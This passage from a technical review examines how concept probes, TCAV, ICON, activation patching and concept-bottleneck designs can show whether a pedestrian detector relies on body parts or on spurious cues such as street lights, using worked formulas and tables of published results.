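The vectors are better evidence. In the best layers, the vector fitted to a single size group had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the vector fitted to all sizes. Two random vectors in a layer with 1,024 filters would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. A vector fitted to one size group sometimes performed worse on that group than the vector fitted to all sizes, so the network must encode the different sizes at least partly in the same way.

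The match is still far from perfect, since a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The far group deviated most, and a car has the most time to brake for these pedestrians. For a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a person 80 pixels tall is about 35 metres away, so the results don't cover anyone much farther away.

Later work suggests that a concept does not always correspond to a single vector. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted a separate vector to each image in six networks, including the detectors YOLOv5 and DETR. The vectors for "car" formed groups, some for near cars and some for distant ones. The vectors for cars, buses and trucks also overlapped.

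This doesn't contradict the result for body parts. Near and distant legs could form separate clusters of activations that lie on the same side of one dividing plane, and a single vector would then find both. But a vector can score well on average and still miss a small cluster. Mikriukov and colleagues found that fitting one vector to as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller groups. For night driving, it would be worth checking whether lit and unlit legs form separate groups.

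### Recent work on driving models

Researchers have recently applied such methods to networks that plan a car's route as well as to detectors. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes to look for a model's own plans and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) places probes throughout models that combine images and text, whereas earlier studies usually examined only certain components. A tester could use this approach to find out whether information about a pedestrian reaches the later stages of such a model.

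A probe finds only the concepts that someone has labelled. Sparse autoencoders don't need these labels, because they learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. A person then looks at the images that activate a feature and tries to name it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a model that plans a path from a single camera. To check what the features meant, they made pairs of images that differed only in the colour of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign, and found features that responded systematically to these changes.

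In a pedestrian detector, the same method might find a feature for street lamps that nobody had thought to look for. Counterfactual edits could then show whether the feature responds to the lamp itself or to something that often appears with it, such as darkness.

### When street lights and pedestrians occur together

Probe images usually come from the same kind of streets as the training images, so they tend to contain the same correlations. The invented crops can show what this does to a concept vector. Suppose a network encodes the two concepts entirely separately, so that the activation for each crop is

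a = s·u + t·w + noise.

Here s is +1 if the crop contains a street light and −1 otherwise, t is +1 if it contains a pedestrian and −1 otherwise, and u and w are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Since s and t agree on 95% of the crops, their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

A simple way to get a concept vector is to average the activations of all the positive examples. For street lights, the average is u + 0.9w, and for pedestrians it is 0.9u + w. The cosine similarity of these averages is 1.8/1.81, or about 0.99, although the true directions have a similarity of 0. A tester would conclude that the network barely distinguishes street lights from pedestrians, but the similarity comes entirely from the probe images.

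A fitted classifier can do better, because the exceptions show which direction really belongs to the concept. With least squares, the vector for street lights is proportional to u + k·w, where

k = 0.9σ² / (0.19 + σ²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 0.1, k is about 0.05 and the two fitted vectors have a similarity of only 0.09. If σ is 1, k is about 0.76 and the similarity is 0.96. So the mixing is worst for concepts that the network encodes faintly, and a tester is most likely to have doubts about exactly those concepts.

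Correlations in the training data can have a similar effect. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes. When every combination was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar. They became slightly similar when triangles were the only red shapes. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

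In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied networks trained to output concepts directly. They generated training images of six three-dimensional shapes, varied the correlation between two of them, a ring (torus) and a many-sided ball (icosphere), and tested the networks on images without that correlation. Accuracy for the ring stayed high, but accuracy for the ball fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, the same figure as for the invented crops. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations. When the two shapes always occurred together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the ring and 43.1% for the ball. The network had learned the ring, which was easier, and was using it to predict the ball.

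Real traffic signs gave a similar result. Two of the concepts were the digits 1 and 2, which had a correlation of 0.64. Erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the network's output for either digit, but erasing the 2 changed both.

These networks could adjust all their weights to exploit a correlation, whereas a probe can only combine existing activations. But training can still lead a probe for street lights to rely on pedestrians instead. On the invented crops, a probe that detected only pedestrians could score 95%.

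Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain just one. A true street-light probe should do about equally well on both sets, while the probe that finds only pedestrians would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Like the breakdown by group described earlier, this check requires images that are exceptions to the correlation.

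### The choice of probe images

Different probe images can change the answer even if nobody has planted a correlation. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to analyse one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Network dissection gave 60 of the 123 units they compared very different labels depending on the collection. It labelled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

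They also fitted vectors for 32 concepts, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The vectors worked fairly well on test images from their own collection. On average, a random image with the concept scored higher than a random one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. In a layer with hundreds of units, many different directions can separate the same examples, and the fitted direction depends on the collection. Results for each vector on the other collection would have been useful, since two different directions might both find the concept.

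The background can influence a vector in the same way. Schwalbe and colleagues fitted vectors for more than 50 concepts in seven networks, then cut the objects out of test images and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The table shows how IoU on three kinds of background differed from IoU on arbitrary backgrounds. "Single vector" is Net2Vec, and "averaged vector" is the mean of vectors fitted to individual images.

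| Concept | Method | Fields | Roads | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Single vector | +1.1% | −2.3% | −6.9% |
| Person | Averaged vector | +3.9% | +1.9% | −10.7% |
| Street sign | Single vector | +9.5% | −9.7% | −19.7% |
| Street sign | Averaged vector | +3.7% | −5.3% | −11.3% |

The vectors for "person" were fairly stable outside the cluttered machinery scenes. Those for "street sign" worked better in fields than on roads, although one would expect the opposite if they relied on familiar surroundings. Some road backgrounds probably contained other signs, and detecting those would count as errors, but Schwalbe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole drop. A thin object may be hard to separate from a busy street behind it. The same would be true of a street lamp, so a poor score for "street light" would not prove that the detector ignores street lights.

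The choice of negative examples also affects how accurate a concept vector is. In a network that detects skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. Vectors for irrelevant details such as rulers and dark corners reached 80% to 90%, probably because these are simpler to recognise. Similarly, a probe might find street lights more easily than legs, even in a detector that relies mainly on legs.

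### Layers and positions

A vector belongs to one layer, and its counterpart in another layer may represent something slightly different. In one of the networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained on artificial shapes, probes recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested. But for one shape, the cross, the usual score for a concept's influence was positive in one layer and negative in the next. Nicolson and colleagues also proved that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect on the network only under conditions that are unlikely in practice. A tester who reports a result from one layer may therefore have picked the layer that gives the desired answer, even if by accident.

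Position is mainly a problem for vectors fitted to a whole layer. When Nicolson and colleagues used probe images with red objects only on the left, the vector represented "red on the left". In street images, lamps are usually near the top and legs near the bottom, so a whole-layer vector for "street light" could respond to anything bright in the upper part of the image, including the moon. To check for this, the tester can split the vector by grid position and plot the length of each part. If nearly all the weight lies in one region, the vector depends on position. Net2Vec largely avoids this problem because it uses the same weights at every position.

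### Better probe images

Most of these problems shrink if the concepts vary independently in the probe images. For limbs and street lights, the tester could use a group-balanced set like the one described earlier for testing detectors. The correlation is then zero, so k in the earlier formula is also zero and the fitted vectors recover the true directions u and w. If the vectors are still similar on balanced images, the network itself has probably mixed the concepts.

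The negative examples should include things that a probe could mistake for the concept. For legs, these are torsos, bollards and people whose legs are hidden behind a car. For street lights, they are headlights, lit windows and bare poles. Without the negative examples for legs, a probe for "leg" may detect pedestrians instead. This is a real risk, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, bathrooms were easier to detect from a network's activations than toilets or showers.

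Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the training images. A tester can follow this advice and still remove the correlation found in the training set by keeping the same cameras, resolution and kinds of street, and changing only how often the concepts occur together. Unlike COCO, ADE20k has labels for street lights, but it is a general collection of scenes, so a tester would probably have to label some driving images as well.

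If too few natural images contain only one of the concepts, the tester can give those images more weight. Heidemann and colleagues did this when training their networks. At a correlation of 0.94, giving such images 14 times the normal weight raised accuracy for the ball from 71.9% to 80.6%, though training on uncorrelated images gave higher accuracy.

Edited or simulated images can supply the missing combinations. Schwalbe and colleagues fitted new vectors to objects pasted onto random backgrounds. These vectors did better on unfamiliar backgrounds and little or no worse on the original ones, and one new background per image was enough. "Person" was among the concepts that improved most consistently. If a vector still does badly on one kind of background after this, the problem is more likely to be in the network than in the probe images.

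### A readable concept may go unused

If a tester takes all these precautions and finds clear, separate vectors for legs and street lights, the layer contains information about both in a form that a later layer could easily read. But the procedure doesn't show that a later layer does read it. As Lee, Lanza and Wermter point out, the probe is trained separately from the network, so the network need not rely on the features the probe finds.

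A detector may encode a concept without using it to find pedestrians. If it also detects cars and traffic signs, it needs features for poles and bright lights. If it was trained from a general image model, it may have kept features that its current task never needed. Gagvani and colleagues found that adding a small component trained on their features reduced a driving model's errors in choosing a path by 3.44%, more than the same component did without the features. This shows that the features contain useful information, though the original model may have made little use of it.

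A negative result also does not prove that the network fails to encode legs. The layer may encode them in a way that no weighted sum can capture, or another layer may encode them better. The probe images may have been too few or badly labelled.

A detector that follows the limb rule and one that follows the street-light rule could therefore give identical results in all these tests if both encode limbs and street lights. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the activations along each concept's vector and see whether the detector's boxes and confidence scores change.

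## How can one tell whether the decision uses an encoded concept?

The simplest test is to push a layer's activations slightly along the vector for street lights. If the score for a pedestrian rises, the later layers respond to that direction.

### A slope along the concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into the first widely used test, which they called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Let a be a layer's activations for one image, h(a) the score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

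D = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε

for a very small ε. This is the directional derivative, the slope of the score in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class for which D is positive. If D is positive for 450 of 500 images of pedestrians, the TCAV score is 0.9. In a pedestrian detector, h could be the confidence of the box that best fits a labelled person.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if the images have nothing to do with a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, with different random negative examples. They accept a result only if the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random images.

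To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. The captions always named the object in one training set and were partly or wholly random in the others. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people shown heatmaps for two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

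TCAV showed that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested when an existing image classifier recognised dumbbells. Photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them, so in this case the limbs were the spurious feature.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of D. If a detector's score were the limb signal plus a thousandth of the light signal, D would be positive for both concepts on every image, and both would get the maximum TCAV score of 1. Reporting the average size of D as well would reveal the difference. D is also a slope, so it describes only the effect of tiny changes. A detector's score might stay the same when the light signal weakens slightly, but the detector might still miss the pedestrian when the signal disappears.

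### Why testing one concept at a time fails

Concepts that occur together cause a more serious problem. Let L be the strength of the limb signal in an image and S the strength of the street-light signal. Suppose each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the detector's score f equals L, so the detector does not use S.

A tester who has labels only for street lights fits a line that predicts f from S. Its slope is

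Cov(f, S) / Var(S) = Cov(L, S) / 1 = 0.9.

The street light seems to have a strong effect and to explain 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the score. If the tester also has labels for limbs and fits f = b₁L + b₂S, least squares gives two equations, one for the covariance with each signal:

b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 1

0.9b₁ + b₂ = 0.9.

Subtracting 0.9 times the first equation from the second leaves 0.19b₂ = 0. So b₂ is 0 and b₁ is 1, which is the correct answer.

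The joint fit works this well only if the labels are accurate. Suppose the limb labels contain random errors with a variance of 0.25, perhaps because annotators cannot judge how visible a leg is at night. The fit then gives about 0.43 for limbs and 0.51 for the street light, although the detector still ignores street lights. The street light's value is above zero because the light helps predict the part of the limb signal that the labels missed.

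TCAV has the same problem when its concept vectors are mixed. In the earlier example, the fitted vector for street lights was proportional to u + k·w, where u was the true direction for street lights and w the direction for pedestrians. If a detector depends only on w, its slope along the fitted vector is positive for every image, however small k is, so the TCAV score for street lights is 1. Refitting the vector 500 times would not help, because every refit would include the same k·w term.

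Nicolson and colleagues observed this in a trained network. Its task included recognising striped triangles, and triangles were the only red shapes in its training data. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the striped-triangle class. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not need the colour.

### Dividing the credit among all the concepts

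*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) applies the joint approach to whole layers. Its method, ICON, estimates what share of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others. The tester first labels a few hundred images with every available concept and with the outcome, which for a pedestrian detector would be whether a pedestrian is present.

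Partial least squares then finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. The program subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, stopping when a new one would add less than 1%. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept's share is the variance it explains that the concepts ranked above it did not. The shares of all the concepts, plus an unexplained remainder, add up to 1.

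In the example with f = L, limbs have the larger weight and go first. They explain all of f, so the street light gets 0% of the credit. If the street light went first, it would get 81% and limbs 19%. The data alone cannot determine how to divide the credit, so the ranking is a convention, which Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false alarms.

They tested ICON on simulated images in which they knew what mattered. Each image was 64 pixels square, with 16 visual attributes, such as the position and colour of a shape. Of 100 labelled concepts, 15 influenced the images. The other 85 could not affect the network, but 60 of them were correlated with a concept that did, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The true importance of a concept was the share of a layer's variance that resulted from changing it in the simulation. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts per network.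 They compared ICON with seven other methods:

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Marginal R² | variance in the activations that the concept explains alone |
| Partial R² | variance lost when the concept leaves a regression on all of them |
| Shapley R² | variance the concept adds, averaged over all orders |
| Standardised coefficients | size of the concept's coefficients in a joint regression |
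| Linear probe | how well the activations predict the concept |
| TCAV | how far the TCAV score is from 0.5 |
| TCAV with signal vectors | the same, using the difference between average activations with and without the concept |

The error is the share of total importance that a method gives to the wrong concepts, from 0 to 1. In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. For the network's final score, partial R² had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15. The probe and TCAV do not measure shares of variance, so their errors partly reflect their different scales.

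As the correlation of irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that the linear probe assigned to them rose by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. In the later hidden layer, ICON reached its best accuracy with about 250 labelled images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it. Still, an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the importance was assigned to the wrong concepts.

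### ICON on trained shortcuts

Rane and colleagues illustrate the method's purpose with a diagram of two hypothetical models, in which the settings of a medical scanner explain most of the more accurate model's predictions. They also planted a similar shortcut in real photographs of skin by adding the circular edge of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each version. Removing the edge from the test images lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 7.0 percentage points, depending on how often it had appeared in training. Across these networks, ICON's estimate of the edge's importance for the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the explained variance.

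They then tested the network trained on images without the lens, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance ICON assigned to the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's figure rose as high as 12%. Both versions of TCAV also assigned the lens substantial importance. This network and one trained on the shortcut both encoded the lens in their early layers, but only the second carried it through to the output. Comparing layers therefore helps to distinguish a concept that a network only encodes from one that it uses.

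For brain scans, nobody knew in advance which concepts a network's decisions used. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON indicated that its output mainly reflected sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A second network estimated people's age from their scans with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because older people are more often retired. A separate statistical test, which controlled for age and the other leading concepts, found no significant link between employment status and the output. It found a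 significant link for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

### What ICON can miss

ICON's results depend on which concepts the tester includes. If the detector's score is L and the tester leaves out limbs and the outcome, the street light again gets 81%. Including the outcome would move most of that credit to "pedestrian", but would not show whether the detector recognises pedestrians by their limbs, faces or clothes. Rane and colleagues recommend using every concept that has labels. They also point out that the unexplained share combines the effects of missing concepts and of concepts that the layer encodes in a way no weighted sum can capture.

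The rule for ranking concepts can also hide a real shortcut. Suppose the detector's score is 0.6L + 0.4S, where L stands for limbs and S for the street light, so the light contributes substantially. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, limbs are ranked first because their weight is slightly larger, and they get about 97% of the credit, leaving about 3% for the light. On images where the two are unrelated, limbs would get 69% and the light 31%. A tester should therefore use test images in which limbs and street lights are uncorrelated, as with the probe images in the previous section. In the experiment with increasingly strong shortcuts, Rane and colleagues used test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30.

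ICON does not change anything inside the network, so Rane and colleagues treat its results as suspicions to confirm by other tests.

### Changing the activations

A causal test changes part of a layer's activations, runs the remaining layers and measures the output. The tester can change a single unit, a direction or one of the features found by a sparse autoencoder. Setting its value to zero or to its average is called ablation. Activation replacement, also called patching, uses the value from a second image instead. If a is the original value, a′ the new one and m the chosen output, the effect is

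m(image, with a set to a′) − m(image).

To remove a direction v of length 1, the tester subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a·v)v.

Suppose again that the directions u for street lights and w for pedestrians are perpendicular and that the detector's score is a·w. Removing u leaves the score unchanged, so the detector does not use street lights, although it encodes them. A TCAV test with the true direction u would also be correct, because the score's slope along u is zero.

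But if the tester removes a fitted vector that mixes the two, the result is wrong. With k = 0.76, the value calculated earlier for faintly encoded concepts, the score of a crop with both a light and a pedestrian falls from 1 to about 0.15, which makes the detector appear to rely heavily on street lights. With k = 0.05, the score falls only to about 0.95. A causal test therefore still needs a clean concept vector.

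It also matters whether the test strengthens or weakens a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small model in which a learned feature pointed opposite to the true one. Strengthening the feature pushed the output into a range that the model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero, although the feature did influence the output. Trying both changes would guard against this.

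### How deep in the network to look

The layer matters as well, because information spreads as it passes through a network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took pairs of images that were the same except for one cue, such as the background behind a bird. They replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it, one layer at a time, and calculated how much of the cue's effect this removed:

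W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

Suppose erasing a street light from the image lowers a score from 2.0 to 1.2, and replacing the activations at its location instead lowers the score to 1.3. The drops are 0.8 and 0.7, so W is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

Wang and Lu applied this test to the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, W fell to a low value at some layer and stayed low. This happened at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. By then, the cue's influence had spread to other locations. A tester who replaced the activations around a lamp only in a late layer might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the detector ignored the lamp. Testing several layers, including early ones, avoids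 this mistake.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A tester who does not know which shortcut to look for can search the network's features for one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure for this called SHIFT, which estimates how much each feature found by sparse autoencoders affects a classifier's output. A person then looks at examples that activate the influential features and marks the features that should be irrelevant to the task. The researchers set those features to zero and, if necessary, retrain the last layer.

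The demonstration of SHIFT used text classifiers built on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers had to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A person marked 55 of 67 influential features as irrelevant for Pythia, and 43 of 46 for Gemma. The test biographies had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

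| Version of the classifier | Pythia, average | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, average | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Marked features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked features removed, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

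The original Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, and removing the marked features reduced this to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing random features changed almost nothing, so the drop did not come merely from removing features. The researchers retrained the last layer on the same biased data, but it could no longer use the gender features.

This is encouraging for the hardest version of the street-light case, where every pedestrian in the training data stands near a light. A person could still recognise a street-lamp feature and mark it. Removing the feature would then show whether the detector used it.

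A street scene contains far more that could influence the output than a biography does. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used a related approach on image classifiers, in which people chose edits to reduce spurious correlations. The researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand and found those in the middle layers harder to interpret than those in early or late layers, because some stood for things like the space between two objects.

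SHIFT also requires someone to decide which features are irrelevant. A street-lamp feature is easy to judge, but people may disagree about a pavement feature.

### Spurious features in convolutional networks and transformers

How easily a tester can remove a shortcut depends on how the network stores it. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) looked for units that respond mainly to a spurious feature. They made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each unit in the second-to-last layer, kept only its hottest area and calculated what share of it fell on the spurious feature. The average share over 50 images is the neuron spurious score, which runs from 0 to 1.

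One dataset consisted of skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign marks and none of the malignant ones. In the convolutional network ResNet18, units scored between 0 and 0.8, so some responded almost entirely to the patch, some to the skin and many to both. The transformer ViT-B/16 averaged 0.23, compared with 0.40 in ResNet18, and had no clear group of patch units. Some of its attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, linked the patch directly to the diseased skin.

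The researchers disconnected the ResNet18 units that scored above 0.7. Accuracy on malignant images with a patch, the worst group, rose only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, although the average score of the remaining units hardly changed (0.39 instead of 0.40). The same treatment raised the transformer's accuracy on its worst group from 16% to 76%, while the average score rose slightly.

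The neuron spurious score shows which part of an image a unit responds to but gives little information about how the last layer uses the unit's output. A unit that responds to street lights could even help a detector correct for glare. The score also has the weaknesses of the heatmaps used to calculate it.

### Backup pathways

A network may have two ways to reach the same answer, so removing one may have no visible effect. Le and colleagues found an example by pruning the trained ResNet18 to the 80% of its weights that worked best on training data with one group of images left out. When they left out benign images with no patch, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%, but accuracy on benign images with a patch stayed at 99% because the network could still recognise them by the patch. When they left out benign images with a patch, accuracy on that group also remained high, because the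 network could still recognise benign skin.

A tester who removed only the patch pathway and looked only at benign images with a patch would conclude that the network did not use the patch. A pedestrian detector could behave the same way on lit streets, where limbs and street lights both point to the right answer. As with edited images, testing all four combinations (removing neither pathway, each one alone, and both) would reveal that one pathway can back up the other.

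Pathways can also overlap. The second search also reduced accuracy on malignant images without a patch, from 57% to about 49%, so the weights it removed were useful for more than recognising patches. Similarly, a detector may perform worse after an ablation for reasons unrelated to the concept the tester meant to remove.

### Activations that no image would produce

Setting a feature to zero, like blacking out part of a photograph, can put the network in a state that no real image would cause. If a unit's activation is between 3 and 5 for every street scene, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers even if they do not use the unit to find pedestrians.

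Replacing the activation with one from a matching image is less disruptive, because the new value comes from the same network processing a similar scene. But the combination of old and new activations can still be unnatural. For example, if the tester replaces only the activations at the lamp's location, the surrounding activations still reflect its glow.

Controls help measure the disruption. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared removing a chosen feature with removing a random one. It also passed activations through the sparse autoencoder without removing anything, because the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can itself change the output. It removed a feature either at its most active location or at all 49 positions in the layer. For a street with several lamps, a tester would need to remove the feature at every position.

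If removing the street-lamp feature changes the detector's output much more than either control does, disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. But a random feature may rarely be active, so a fair control should be about as strong as the feature being tested.

### Concepts that nobody has named

A detector may rely on something the tester has no label for, such as the colour of artificial light or the texture of trouser fabric. TCAV cannot test an unlabelled concept, and ICON can only count its contribution as part of the unexplained share. That share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin networks that Rane and colleagues examined in detail, including the network that had never seen the lens. A large unexplained share is therefore normal and does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

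Sparse features need no labels in advance, but people can misname them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that the patches of an image where a feature is active can differ from the patches that cause it to be active, because a vision transformer passes information between patches. A feature that is active on the pavement might be a response to the lamp above it. To find the cause, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches in order of their estimated influence on the feature. Its activation returned much faster than when they chose patches by where the feature was active.

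A tester can find out whether the feature matters without naming it correctly, because removing it changes the output by the same amount whatever it is called. But the tester needs the correct name to predict on which roads the detector will fail.

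## Can a detector be built or retrained to rely on body parts?

If a detector relies on street lights, its developers can redesign it around body parts or retrain it on data in which street lights no longer help it detect pedestrians.

Engineers first built detectors for separate body parts mainly to cope with obstructions. If a parked car covers a pedestrian's legs, a detector for the head and shoulders can still respond. *Part-Level Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2018) lists a series of methods that combined part detection with neural networks to find partly hidden people. More recent designs also aim to let people check which parts the network has recognised.

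### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. Koh and colleagues proposed it in 2020. The first half of the model, g, turns an image x into a short list of concept scores c, such as 0.9 for "leg" and 0.1 for "wheel". The second half, f, receives only these scores and outputs the label y:

c = g(x), y = f(c).

If "street light" is not on the list, a street light should be unable to affect the answer. A tester can also overwrite a score, for example by setting "leg" to 0, and see whether the answer changes.

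Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, describe three ways to do it. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising

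(error in y) + λ·(error in c),

where λ determines how much the concept errors count.

This is easiest for classifying a single image crop. A full detector also has to place a box, and a list of visible body parts does not determine where the box should go.

### Clustering features around body parts

The doctoral thesis *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) extends an ordinary detector with a branch that recognises body parts. For each cell of a grid, the basic detector predicts whether a pedestrian's centre lies there, how large the box should be and how far to shift it. A second version, CSOS, also labels each pixel as head, torso, arm, leg or background. The concept-based version, CPD, assigns these labels by measuring distances.

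At each place on the grid, the network has a list of activations z. CPD learns one concept vector c for each body part and calculates the squared distance

Δ = Σ (z_k − c_k)².

The concept vectors described earlier were directions that a tester fitted to a finished network. These are points, and the network learns them during its own training. CPD then converts the distance into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), with t = β·(μ − Δ)/σ + η.

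Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance Δ, and β and η are learned in training. The probability exceeds ½ when Δ is less than the critical distance, μ + ση/β. Suppose that for legs, μ = 1, σ = 0.2, β = 2 and η = −6. The critical distance is then 0.4. A place at distance 0.1 gets a probability of 95%, and a place at distance 1 gets about 0.2%.

Two additional loss terms organise the activations. The first pulls activations on each body part towards that part's concept vector, such as those on legs towards the leg vector. The second pushes all other activations away from that vector, up to three times the critical distance. It penalises background activations near a concept vector 100 times as heavily as activations on other body parts.

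CPD separates body parts from background much more clearly than CSOS does. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect separation, CPD scored 0.85 and CSOS 0.52. Feifel proposes such scores as evidence for a safety argument. The separation remained clear when the brightness, contrast or saturation of the images changed. Changing the hue had the largest effect, lowering a stricter version of the score by 0.11, so it would be worth testing CPD under the orange light of older street lamps.

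Naming the parts also solved a problem with an earlier detector by Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, described in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (2021). That detector compared each place in an image with reference points for the centre of a pedestrian. It learned these points without labels for their meaning. When Feifel later looked at the pedestrians closest to each of four such points, it was hard to tell how the groups differed.

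However, CPD's branch for predicting boxes runs parallel to its branch for recognising body parts, and both read the same activations, so CPD is not a concept bottleneck. The only link between the branches is a final rule that discards any box containing no body-part pixels. The rule can remove a false alarm beside a street light on an empty pavement, but it cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the detector drew no box. Nothing prevents the box branch from using the street light. Feifel acknowledges that no part of the network assembles the recognised parts into a person, and leaves this to future work. To find out whether CPD's boxes depend on limbs, a tester would still need to change the limb activations and measure the effect on the boxes.

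### Detection errors and transfer to real images

Feifel trained the detectors on 2,975 real images from Cityscapes, a dataset of cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, or on 9,885 synthetic images from SynPeDS, and tested them on 500 real or 696 synthetic images. The table gives the miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms. Only "ghost" detections count as false alarms, not badly placed boxes around real people. ConDA is a version of CPD also trained on unlabelled real images.

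| Training images | Test images | Detector | Near pedestrians missed | Farther pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | CSOS | 2.71% | 1.95% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | CPD | 2.44% | 1.69% |
| Synthetic | Real | CSOS | 11.74% | 19.73% |
| Synthetic | Real | CPD | 9.98% | 17.53% |
| Synthetic, and real without labels | Real | ConDA | 3.09% | 9.27% |
| Real | Real | CSOS | 0.24% | 3.58% |

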